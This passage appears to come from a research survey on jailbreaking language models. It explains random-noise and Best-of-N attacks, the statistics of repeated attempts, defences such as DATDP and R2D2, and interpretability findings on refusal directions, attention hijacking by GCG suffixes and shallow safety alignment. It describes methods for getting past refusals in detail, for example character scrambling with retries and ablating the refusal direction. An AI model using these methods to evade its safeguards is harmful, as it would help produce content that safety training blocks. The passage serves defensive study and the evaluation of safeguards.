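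The likely cause is how tokenisers treat spaces. They usually join a space to the next word, so a space on its own is a rare token. Lin and colleagues looked for lone spaces in 10,000 samples of web text and found that, with five of six tokenisers, a number came next at least 96% of the time. After a lone space, a model is therefore likely to write a number and start a list, and a reply that starts as a list seldom turns into a refusal. With the space, Vicuna began 82% of its replies with a number and Mistral 97%. Without the space, neither model began its replies with a number. The explanation fits the original Llama less well, because its replies began with another space instead of a number.

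Training can reduce this weakness. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna on 1,000 ordinary instructions, once unchanged and once with a space token in front of each example. The space attack succeeded 99% of the time on the first model and 23% on the second. Other punctuation marks still worked on the second model.

### Stochastic Monkeys

Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, tested random changes that any user can make to a message. They used 450 harmful requests and 17 open models, three of them versions with extra safety training. For each request they made 25 altered copies, either by inserting a random string at the start, at the end or somewhere in between, or by replacing, adding or deleting scattered characters. The affected characters amounted to only 5% of the request's length. The models always picked the most likely token, so any difference between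 the 25 replies came from the noise.

Random changes raised the success rate by up to 11 to 21 percentage points on the safety-trained models Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2. Changing scattered characters worked better than inserting strings, in some cases at least twice as well. Vega and colleagues suggest that scattered changes alter more of the tokens in the request itself. The model can still understand the altered request, but the request no longer resembles the text on which the model learned to refuse.

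To allow for judge errors over 25 tries, the researchers labelled 1,220 sets of 25 replies by hand. When the noise consisted of replaced characters, the false positive rate would have been 19.7% if one flagged reply had been enough to count a set as a success. They required at least three, which reduced that rate to 4.9% but missed 10.2% of the real successes. This makes the reported gains more believable than most results based on repeated attempts.

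It is less clear how much the noise adds to plain repetition. When Vega and colleagues had the models sample tokens at random, sending the unaltered request 25 times already worked more often than sending it once, and adding noise tended to lower the success rate. Deleting characters still raised it on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Phi 3.

GPT-4o was harder to break than the open models. In November 2024 the judge counted 34.9% of the unaltered requests as answered, and the most effective kind of noise, deletion, raised that share by 9.3 percentage points. A system prompt that encouraged safe answers lowered the success rates of the open models, but noise still raised them significantly. Storing weights at 4-bit precision to save memory made several models easier to break.

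One of the 17 models was a version of Zephyr 7B trained to resist GCG suffixes of 20 tokens. It also resisted random suffixes of about that length or longer, but was weaker against shorter ones. Longer random suffixes also made it refuse more harmless requests, so it had probably learned in part to refuse gibberish, whatever the request.

### Best-of-N

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) took the same idea much further. Its attack scrambles letters within words, randomly changes capitals and replaces some characters, so "Recommend a good novel" might become "RecmomEnd b gOod nvoel". It sends the altered request, has a judge check the reply, and repeats with fresh noise until the judge finds a reply harmful or it has made $N$ tries.

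Given up to 10,000 tries at each of 159 HarmBench requests, the attack succeeded on 89% of them with GPT-4o, 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. When each request was sent once, unaltered, 0.6% succeeded on Claude and none on Gemini. The attack also succeeded on 52% of requests to a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, a defence that acts inside the model. Similar noise in images and recorded speech also worked. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and their developers have since replaced them several times.

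Most successes on the Claude and GPT models came within the first 100 tries. By then, the attack had a success rate of 41% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% on GPT-4o, where the run cost $9. Adding a prefix that weakens refusals cut the number of tries needed for a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from about 6,000 to 274.

Unlike Vega and colleagues, Hughes and colleagues found that noise raised the success rate far more than repetition did. After 500 tries, the success rate on the strongest model from each of three developers was between 3.5 and 22 times as high with noise as without it. The two studies differ in the models, the number of tries and the strength of the noise, any of which might explain the disagreement. Setting the temperature to 0 lowered the success rate of Best-of-N surprisingly little, by between 0.7 points on Claude 3 Opus and 27.7 on Gemini 1.5 Pro, so most of the attack's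 useful randomness comes from the noise.

Judge errors inflated Best-of-N's score in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, but such errors explain less of these results because Hughes and colleagues read every reply that their judge flagged. However, their standard was generous, since they accepted any relevant information, even if incomplete.

### One attempt and many

A replication on Llama-3-8B shows that an average success rate can be misleading. Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Defense Against the Dark Prompts*, made 5,000 noised versions of each of the 159 requests, or 795,000 prompts. Of these, 26,946 (3.4%) succeeded, though this figure is approximate because Llama-3-8B also served as the judge.

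Suppose that every request had this same rate on every try. The chance of at least one success in 100 tries would then be

$$1-(1-0.034)^{100}\approx 0.97$$

A model that resists 96.6% of single attempts would thus give way on 97% of requests. But requests differ. A model may answer a borderline request on every third try and a very dangerous one almost never. If $p_i$ is the rate for request $i$, the success rate within $N$ tries over $n$ requests is

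$$\mathrm{ASR}(N)=1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)^N$$

In an invented test set, 10% of the requests have a rate of 30%, 40% have a rate of 1%, and 50% have a rate of 0.01%. The average is again 3.4%.

| Tries per request | Success if all rates are equal | Success if rates differ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 29% | 14% |
| 100 | 97% | 36% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 55% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 82% |

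The easy requests account for most of the average, but they succeed within the first few tries. After that, only the harder ones are left, and the attacker's progress keeps slowing.

Experiments show the same gap. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Best-of-N on three open models, with 100 tries at each of 100 requests. The middle column below gives the equal-rates formula's result for each model's single-try rate.

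| Model | Success per try | Expected after 100 tries with equal rates | Measured after 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.3% | 99% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.3% | over 99.9% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.4% | over 99.9% | 92% |

Hughes and colleagues had found that the growth follows a power law on most models,

$$-\log \mathrm{ASR}(N)\approx aN^{-b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the kind of input. The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 100 and 10,000 tries imply a $b$ of about 0.28, so ten times as many tries roughly halve the left-hand side. Fits to the first 1,000 tries predicted the success rates of text attacks at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 points.

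For any single request, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially with the number of tries, much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the power law in the average to differences in success rate between requests. After $N$ tries, the requests that have not yet succeeded are mostly those with a success rate below about $1/N$ per try. If the share of requests with a success rate below $x$ is proportional to $x^b$ for small $x$, the share that has not yet succeeded is proportional to $N^{-b}$. They also proved the converse under mild conditions, that a power law in the average requires the success rates of the hardest requests to be distributed this way.

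Llama 3 8B was an exception. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the attack had broken every request within the limit, presumably before the manual review that reduced the final score to 94%. With no group of nearly unbreakable requests, success grew faster than a power law. The equal-rates formula still overstates how quickly the attack succeeds on models of this kind. At a shared rate of 3.4%, the formula gives 95% success after 87 tries. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) needed 484 on the closely related Llama 3.1 8B in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*.

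A defender who reports only single-attempt rates can therefore be wrong by a large factor, and estimating that factor requires the success rate for each request, not just the average. Feng and colleagues tried each request 100 times, fitted a curve to the spread of rates and predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. Putting the measured rates directly into the formula gave an error of 12 percentage points, because this method treats a request that never succeeded in 100 tries as unbreakable.

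Single-attempt success rates can also misrank attacks or defences. On GPT-4.1-mini, random noise succeeded less often on the first try than suffixes from a model trained to write them, but it had overtaken them by the fifteenth. Zhang and colleagues give an example for defences, using an attack that hides the request in program code. SAGE, which instructs the protected model to assess each request before answering, stopped 99.8% of single tries on Gemma 2 9B, and a separate safety classifier stopped 95.6%. After 100 tries, the attack had succeeded on 12 of 100 requests with SAGE and 10 with the classifier. SAGE loses its advantage because the model generates its safety verdict along with its answer, so each try also produces a new verdict.

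### Tests on newer models

GPT-4.1-mini, released in April 2025, was no safer from noise than the models of 2024. Feng and colleagues measured attack success rates of 89% or 93% after 1,000 tries, depending on the judge.

The evidence for the leading models of 2026 is indirect. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested a family of fixed text transformations, the same general type as Best-of-N's noise. These had a success rate near zero on both Claude models, while attacks that adjust to the model's replies succeeded more often. These rates are per attempt, so they don't show what thousands of attempts would achieve. Zhang and colleagues tested only open models and name testing closed frontier models as the next step.

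Other results suggest that repetition and noise still matter. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, an optimised attack on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 12% of single tries and on 44% of requests when allowed all its tries. Drawing tokens at random was enough to weaken refusals slightly in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), where Qwen3.5-9B refused 86.5% of the harmful prompts in one test when it always picked the most likely token and 83.9% when it sampled at random. Typos also still confuse strong models. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), keyboard errors lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 14.7 points in its thinking mode, more than without thinking. That test measured reasoning rather than refusals, though, and a model that misreads a harmful request may give a useless answer.

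### Why noise breaks both attacks and refusals

Noise can stop jailbreaks, as in SmoothLLM, but also create them, as in Best-of-N, because refusals, like jailbreaks, can be fragile. Some changes to a plain request lead the model to answer it. Even the prompts that Best-of-N finds are unreliable. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful prompts again unchanged, they got harmful replies only 15% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

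The two methods also count replies differently. Suppose each noised copy of a request has a 3.4% chance of producing a harmful reply. An attacker who sends ten copies and needs one success has a 29% chance. If a defender makes ten copies and follows the majority, the final reply is harmful only if at least six copies produce harmful replies, which happens about three times in ten million. Vega and colleagues make a similar point about SmoothLLM's tests, which scored only the reply the defence finally chose.

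Repetition can still help an attacker against a defence that uses voting, because the attacker can keep sending new prompts to the defended system. Zhang and colleagues tested this with their program-code attack against semantic smoothing, which votes over rewritten copies of a prompt. The defence cut the success rate per try by about a third on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, but after 100 tries the success rate was only two and four percentage points lower, respectively. It worked much better on Gemma 2 9B, where it lowered the rate after 100 tries from 97% to 54%. These results probably overstate the defence's effectiveness, since the experiment gave the defence's internal judge the original request, which a real service would not have.

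### A second model that checks each prompt

Armstrong and colleagues proposed a defence called DATDP (Defense Against the Dark Prompts), in which a second language model reads every prompt before the main model does. The second model is told to reason step by step about whether the prompt is dangerous or is an attempt to trick the model, then answer "yes" or "no". Because its answers vary, DATDP repeats the check, five times with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 25 times with Llama-3-8B, and blocks the prompt if more than a third of the answers are "yes".

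| Prompts | Number | Blocked by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Blocked by Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 159 | 100% | 98.7% |
| Successful prompts from the Best-of-N study | 1,045 | 100% | 100% |
| Noised prompts that broke Llama-3-8B | 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Noised prompts that failed on Llama-3-8B | 1,000 | 99.5% | 100% |
| Other noised prompts | 1,590 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Harmless prompts | 250 | 0% | 0.4% |

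Llama-3-8B thus recognised nearly all the prompts it had answered in its normal role. Armstrong and colleagues argue that attackers face conflicting requirements, because a prompt must be intelligible to the main model but not to the evaluator. They expect the defence to make Best-of-N about 500 times harder.

The test has large gaps. The attack prompts all came from attacks on undefended models, and none was adapted to the evaluator, for example by adding text meant to influence its verdict. The harmless set is too small to establish a low false positive rate, since even with no errors in 250 prompts, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%. The harmless prompts also contained no added noise, so the test doesn't show how often DATDP would block people who type badly, which a service would need to know. An evaluator that looks for tricks may treat scrambled text as a warning sign, and Llama-3-8B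 did block noised requests slightly more often than plain ones.

Claude missed seven noised prompts in all, and five of them were versions of two short requests. An attacker might get such requests through much sooner than one would expect from the average.

Zhang and colleagues found much weaker protection from two ordinary safety classifiers, which give one verdict per prompt. Given 100 noised versions of each of 100 requests, LlamaGuard-3-8B let at least one version through for 53 requests. WildGuard did so for 93, even though the software first converted the text to lower case and tidied the spacing. This clean-up was supposed to make the noised versions identical, but it didn't repair scrambled letters, so all 100 versions of a typical request remained different. The gap between these classifiers and DATDP is smaller than it looks, because DATDP's figures are for single prompts, whereas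 these classifiers had to block all 100 versions of a request. The noise was also heavier than in the DATDP test, which may have made the requests harder to recognise.

### Limits on attempts

Best-of-N gets most of its power from repetition, so a service could limit how often a user may try. A cap on all messages helps only if it is low, since the attack on GPT-4o still reached a 50% success rate with 100 tries per request. A cap that low would also restrict the many ordinary users who send more than 100 messages. Capping only refused or blocked prompts would affect fewer of them, because people with harmless aims rarely have a long series of prompts blocked.

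Detection and limits on repeated attempts work much better together. Suppose a prompt with random noise added would succeed 3.4% of the time, and an evaluator like DATDP blocks 99.8% of those successes. If all requests are alike, each attempt then has a 0.0068% chance of success, but an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts still has a 49% chance of succeeding at least once. If the service closes an account after ten blocked prompts, that chance falls to about 0.07% per account.

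An attacker with 1,000 accounts can still make 10,000 tries and so has the same 49% chance. The limit therefore works only as well as the service can recognise attempts that belong together, which is one reason to monitor across many queries. No such limit is possible for a model with public weights, because the attacker runs the model and can try as often as the hardware allows.

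## What the strings do inside the model (2024 to 2026)

If a meaningless suffix or a few typos can switch off a refusal, the refusal must depend on something easy to disturb. Since 2024, researchers have looked for it inside open models, mostly using GCG suffixes. Measurements taken during successful attacks show only what correlates with success. To establish a cause, researchers have to change the model's output or internal values directly and check whether it still refuses.

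### The first words of a reply

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base versions, which had no safety training. The chat versions began nearly all their replies to 330 harmful requests with stock phrases, and Llama's replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time.

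Qi and colleagues tested how much refusal openings matter by supplying them to the base models. Llama's base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests on its own, but to 2.1% when its reply had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Even a model that has not been trained to refuse usually continues a refusal once it has begun. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its apparent effect by changing the first few tokens.

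To see whether it does, the researchers took harmful answers and measured how far the two versions of each model disagreed about every next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D=\sum_{v}p_{\text{chat}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{chat}}(v)}{p_{\text{base}}(v)}$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. Suppose only two tokens are possible. If the chat model gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 and the base model 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence is 1.54. If the chat model gives 0.55 and 0.45 and the base model 0.5 and 0.5, it is 0.005. In both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that. Once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the chat models' success rate for the attacker rose from near zero to over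 50%.

They call this shallow safety alignment and trace it to the training data. People who write example replies rarely begin a harmful answer and then refuse. A model that always opens with a refusal also gives later training no harmful openings to penalise.

These experiments show that the opening of the reply matters, but they changed it directly and did not use suffixes. They explain why GCG can target "Sure, here is" and get the rest of the answer without searching for it. They also help explain why sampling tokens at random sometimes produces a jailbreak, since one unlucky opening may be enough. The pattern was still present in 2026. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that a common training method had little effect deep in the reply, and that changing the order of the training examples increased the effect at tokens 20 to 100 by a factor of 2.7, averaged over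 three models.

### Activations and attention

What happens before the first word of the reply depends on two parts of the model. At every token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called activations. The list starts as the token's embedding, and each layer adds to it. The other part is attention, which moves information between tokens. Each layer has many attention heads, and a head at position $i$ computes

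$$\text{output}_i=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,Wx_j$$

where $x_j$ is the list of activations at position $j$, $W$ selects what the head copies from it, and the weights $A_{ij}$ add up to 1. If a head gives more weight to one token, it has less left for the others.

The sum includes only the current token and earlier ones. A suffix comes after the request, so it can't change the activations at the request's tokens. It can only affect what follows: the last part of the chat template and then the reply. At the last template tokens, the model combines information from the whole prompt and determines how the reply will open. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found much clearer signs of harmfulness in the activations at such template tokens than at the words of the reply, even when researchers inserted the template tokens in the middle of a reply.

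### One direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for refusal in the activations of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group and subtracted:

$$r=\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

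The result is a direction in the space of activations. Since every layer and template token gives its own candidate, they kept the one that controlled refusal best on other instructions. To remove it, they subtracted the part of each activation $x$ that lies along it, with $\hat r$ as $r$ scaled to length 1:

$$x'=x-(\hat r\cdot x)\,\hat r$$

As an example in two dimensions instead of thousands, suppose the refusal direction is $\hat r=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and $x=(2,\,1)$. The component of $x$ along $\hat r$ has length $1.2+0.8=2$. Subtracting it gives $x'=x-2\hat r=(0.8,\,-0.6)$, which has no component along $\hat r$ and keeps the rest of $x$.

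Without this direction, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests. When Arditi and colleagues added it instead, the models refused harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga could be dangerous. These interventions show that the direction affects refusal causally, and the effect was fairly specific, because scores on general knowledge and mathematics barely changed. On HarmBench, removing the direction gave a 79% success rate on Qwen 7B, the same as GCG's, even though GCG searched for a new suffix for each request. On Llama 2 7B, the rate was 80% without the default system prompt but only 23% with it, so something besides the direction can support a refusal.

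The same paper has much less evidence about suffixes. Arditi and colleagues took one suffix that worked on Qwen 1.8B and ran 128 harmful requests alone, with that suffix, and with random strings of the same length. The refusal direction was strong in the plain requests and stayed strong with the random strings, but with the working suffix it fell to about the level of harmless requests. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction had shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. The random-string results show that adding text is not enough to have this effect, but the experiment covers only one suffix and one small model, and it did not test whether the shift in attention stopped the model from refusing.

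*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) later found the same pattern in four models. The most successful suffixes suppressed the direction strongly, and the least successful ones hardly did. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracted the direction from two newer small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and checked that adding or removing it had the expected effect.

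The idea that a single direction controls refusal now looks too simple. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes two corrections from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal, so a model may represent a request as harmful and still answer it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for eleven kinds of refusal and found that they differed, although adding any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) searched for suffixes that suppress the refusal direction in Llama 2 7B. Suppressing it across all layers and tokens worked better than suppressing it only at the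 most influential place, which suggests that refusal doesn't depend on one spot in the network.

### Suffixes that dominate the template tokens

*AttnGCG* (2024) linked successful attacks to attention on the suffix. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) provided causal evidence, working mainly with Gemma 2 2B and repeating the main tests on Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B. When they blocked the attention that carries information from the suffix to the last template tokens, the attacks failed. When they copied that information into a run in which the model would otherwise refuse, the jailbreak returned. The suffix therefore acts through these few tokens just before the reply.

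They then measured the suffix's share of what attention adds to those template tokens, and called this its dominance. GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of other added strings, including random ones, and the request itself contributed less, which is what they mean by hijacking.

Dominance also helps explain why some suffixes are universal. Across 350 suffixes for Gemma, those with more dominance in one of the later middle layers tended to work on more requests, with a rank correlation of 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62). This accounts for about 30% of the variation in rank, so other factors account for much of universality. The pattern held even among attempts that the model refused, so dominance isn't simply a consequence of success.

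Two further experiments deliberately changed dominance. In one, the suffix search rewarded both the usual target and attention from the template tokens to the suffix. In the other, the researchers reduced the strongest 1% of attention contributions from the user's message to a tenth of their size and ran about 1,500 attack prompts.

| Model | Share of requests an ordinary suffix works on | Same, when the search rewards dominance | Attack success, attention unchanged | Attack success, attention damped |
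|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.2% | 20.9% | 60% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35.1% | 38.6% | 60% | 16.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.1% | 9.5% | 60% | 23.7% |

The damping result is strong evidence that GCG relies on this attention, and damping lowered ordinary performance by at most about two points. The effect on universality was large in relative terms on Llama but small on Qwen, where ordinary suffixes already worked on a third of the requests.

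### Attention sinks

Language models give a lot of attention to some tokens even when they mean little, which may make hijacking easier. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025) found this pattern for the first token of a text in all the models they examined, including small ones, and call such a token an attention sink. Sinks appear during pretraining, before any safety training. Punctuation and template tokens can also become sinks.

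*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, found that the tokens of adversarial suffixes tend to become attention sinks. To test whether these sinks affect attack success, it changed how strongly they influenced the model. Amplifying them raised attack success by up to 276%, and damping them reduced it by up to 84%. The results held for several models and kinds of suffix attack.

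Both figures are the largest changes observed, and the increase must be relative to the starting rate. If an attack succeeds on 20% of requests, a 276% increase raises its success rate to 75%, and an 84% relative reduction lowers it to about 3%. A 276% increase is possible only from a starting rate below 27%, so the largest gain came where the attack had been fairly weak.

The paper traces the effect to small changes that each sink token makes to the activations along the refusal direction. Over many layers, these changes add up until little of the refusal signal remains. This connects the attention that suffixes attract with the loss of the refusal direction, which earlier studies had mostly measured without linking the two. It also suggests that retraining a model to refuse may not remove the cause, because sinks come from pretraining.

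### What predicts transfer

Ball and colleagues asked which suffixes work on requests and models other than the ones an attacker used to find them. They made 10,000 GCG suffixes for each of four models, Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 1B, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B, and tried them on 100 requests. The best predictor was what they call suffix push,

$$\Delta=\langle a_{\text{request}},r\rangle-\langle a_{\text{request+suffix}},r\rangle$$

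where $a$ stands for the activations at the end of the message. If a request scores 8 along the refusal direction alone and 3 with the suffix, the push is 5.

When suffixes were transferred between requests on the same model, those with more push succeeded more often on all four models. On Qwen, an increase of one standard deviation in push multiplied the odds of success by about 13, which would turn a 5% chance into 41%. On Llama 3.2, it multiplied the odds by 3.6. Similarity in meaning between the new request and the original explained less than 5% of the variation in success on every model. On Vicuna, success depended more on the request than on the suffix, and requests that only weakly activated the refusal direction were the easiest to jailbreak.

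These are correlations, and they are somewhat unsurprising, because the push measures how far a suffix reduces the model's tendency to refuse, and an attack succeeds only if the model doesn't refuse. The effects in causal tests were much smaller. When Ball and colleagues changed GCG's loss to favour suffixes with more push, the success rate on Llama 3.2 rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings and fell below 1.4% at two stronger ones. Rewording requests to activate the refusal direction less made them slightly easier to jailbreak, with correlations of only 0.08 on Qwen and 0.18 on Llama 3.2.

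The results for transfer between models are weaker still. Ball and colleagues found that push on the target model predicted which suffixes from Llama 3.2 would work on Qwen. Almost no suffixes transferred from Qwen to Llama 3.2, so the analysis in that direction found nothing significant. Suffixes therefore transferred better from Llama 3.2, the harder model to break, than from Qwen.

Angell and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, test more directly why models share weaknesses. They trained one model to imitate another using only harmless data. This made the two models' activations more alike, and jailbreaks then transferred between them more often. The result supports Zou and colleagues' suspicion that suffixes found using Vicuna worked on GPT-3.5 partly because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's replies. Angell and colleagues also found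 that persona prompts transfer far more often than ciphers. They suggest that prompts in ordinary language rely on what models have in common, while ciphers exploit the quirks of one model. That could explain why AutoDAN's readable suffixes transfer better, and why GCG suffixes from Llama 2 7B fail even on Llama 2 13B.

### A harm signal that survives

Some information about the request seems to remain inside the model even when a suffix succeeds. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, studied Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B under several attacks, including GCG. They found that a group of attention heads that normally supports refusal, mostly in the earliest layers, becomes less active during a successful attack. Another group, in the middle layers, responds even more strongly than it does to the plain request.

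Suppressing eight of the early attention heads, with no attack in the prompt, raised the share of harmful requests that Llama 3 answered from 0% to 95%. For Llama 2, the share rose to 82%. Suppressing about 20 randomly chosen heads gave shares of only 4% and 10%, respectively. Suppressing a few specific heads is therefore enough to remove most refusals, but Yin and colleagues acknowledge that real attacks may also work in other ways.

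During successful attacks, the middle layers kept 56% of their usual response to harmful requests on Llama 2 and 72% on Llama 3. Two explanations could reconcile these figures with the finding by Arditi and colleagues that the refusal direction fell to the level of harmless requests. First, Yin and colleagues averaged the size of each head's contribution and ignored its sign, so heads that work against refusal count as much as heads that support it, and the average can stay high even when the contributions cancel out. Second, harmfulness and refusal are separate signals, so a model could keep the harmfulness signal and lose the refusal signal. A defender could in principle read the surviving harmfulness signal, and some of the internal detectors in the next section try to.

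### Where the accounts fit and where they compete

Most of these findings describe different stages of one process. The suffix draws attention at the last template tokens, the refusal direction weakens there, the model opens with "Sure" instead of "I cannot", and shallow safety training does little to stop it after that. Researchers have tested each link between these stages by intervening in at least one model, but they have rarely tested all the links in the same model.

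The studies agree less about whether a suffix merely distracts the model or also pushes it towards compliance. Suppose an attention head gives a weight of 0.8 to a request that contributes 10 to the refusal direction, and the rest to neutral text, so the head writes 8. If a suffix takes 0.8 of the attention and leaves the request with 0.2, the head writes only 2, even if the suffix contributes nothing. If each unit of attention to the suffix also contributes −2, the total falls to 0.4. The attention shift that Arditi and colleagues saw fits either explanation. However, Yin and colleagues found that the attack's tokens contribute negatively to the early heads, and the study of sinks also describes changes that work against refusal, so distraction alone probably doesn't explain how suffixes work.

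A suffix that pushes the model must carry content that the model responds to. *Unleashing the Unseen*, by Zhao, Li and colleagues, argues that suffixes are features, meaning patterns the model has learned to respond to, and shows that features taken from harmless data can serve as suffixes. This fits Ji and colleagues' finding that Vicuna often paraphrased gibberish suffixes as readable instructions about tone or format.

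Attention explains strings placed before the request (prefixes) less well than it explains suffixes. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, used GCG to find prefixes and suffixes for five models with about 7 billion parameters. Prefixes succeeded more often than suffixes on Qwen2.5 (60% against 45%) and less often on Mistral (71% against 94%), with smaller differences on the other three. When a prefix succeeded, attention in most layers stayed mainly on the request. Eddoubi and colleagues conclude that the link between attention and success depends on the string's position. This doesn't refute the hijacking account, because they measured attention from the reply's tokens rather than from the template. A prefix can also alter the activations at the request's tokens, which a suffix can't. The model might then attend to the request as usual, but with a weaker signal of harm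 in those activations.

### Large models and random noise

The refusal direction has the widest support, since Arditi and colleagues tested it in models of up to 72 billion parameters. The detailed evidence on suffixes comes mostly from models with 1 to 13 billion. Yin and colleagues made a preliminary check on Llama 3 70B but had few successful attacks to examine. Even for their smaller models, only 2% to 3% of roughly 10,000 attack samples turned a refusal into a harmful answer. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) also reports few successful attacks on some models. With the same search budget, GCG succeeded on 41% of requests to Mistral 7B, 6.7% to Qwen2.5 7B and none to Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers can therefore learn least from these methods about the models that resist suffixes best. Outside researchers can't see the activations of the leading closed models, so whether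 the same mechanism operates in them is an open question.

Noise-based jailbreaks have had much less study of this kind. Arditi et al. and Ben-Tov et al. used random strings only as controls, and on average those strings neither suppressed the refusal direction nor dominated the template tokens. This is consistent with the success of Best-of-N, which needs only one unusual string among many.

Scattered typos may also work in a different way. Because they change the request's own tokens, they could weaken the signs of harm in those tokens instead of drawing attention away from them. Researchers could test this by measuring how strongly many noised copies of the same request activate the refusal direction, then checking whether the copies that succeed are the ones that activate it least.

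## Training and internal detectors as defences (2024 to 2026)

A suffix weakens the refusal signal just before the reply begins, and ordinary safety training does little to stop a harmful answer once it has started. Since 2024, researchers have tried to fix these weaknesses in the model itself, either by training it differently or by monitoring and adjusting its activations while it runs. Both approaches need access to the model's weights, so developers and people who run open models can use them, but customers of a hosted service can't.

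### R2D2: training against GCG

Adversarial training means attacking a model during training and teaching it to respond correctly anyway. Jain and colleagues tried a simple version in 2023 with a fixed set of harmful prompts, but it did not make the model robust. Generating fresh attacks seemed to take too much compute, because GCG needed about 20 minutes on a data-centre GPU to make one string for a 7-billion-parameter model.

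Mazeika and colleagues reduced the cost by reusing strings. Their method, R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts and repeats four steps:

1. Draw eight prompts from the pool at random.
2. Run five GCG steps on each of them against the model in its current state.
3. Train the model on the updated prompts, and on ordinary conversations to keep it useful.
4. After every 50 updates of the model, replace 20% of the pool with new starting strings.

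R2D2 takes 20,000 GCG steps over 500 updates, and took 16 hours on eight GPUs. Running a full 500-step search for each of the 4,000 prompts drawn would take two million steps, or about eight weeks on one GPU.

The training minimises two losses on each attack prompt $x$. If $t$ is the affirmative opening that GCG aims for and $r$ is a fixed refusal, they are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}}=-\log\bigl(1-p(t\mid x)\bigr),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}}=-\log p(r\mid x)$$

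The away loss makes the harmful opening less likely, and the toward loss makes the refusal more likely.

The away loss also shows why a fixed set of attacks teaches so little. Its gradient is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}}=\frac{p(t\mid x)}{1-p(t\mid x)}\,\nabla\log p(t\mid x)$$

Suppose a string gives the harmful opening a probability of 0.6. The fraction in front is then 1.5. Once training reduces the probability to 0.001, the fraction is about 0.001, and training on the string changes the model almost no further. But changing two or three tokens might make the string work again. A fixed set never contains that new version, whereas R2D2 searches for it in its next few GCG steps.

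GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests to a Mistral 7B model trained with R2D2, compared with 31.8% on Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most resistant open models at the time. Running GCG for longer did not help much, because the search could not reach a low loss. The improvement was smaller for attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, and Mazeika and colleagues suggested that training might need to include several kinds of attack. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) later reported a 100% success rate against R2D2 with prompts of a different form.

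### Attacks on embeddings and activations

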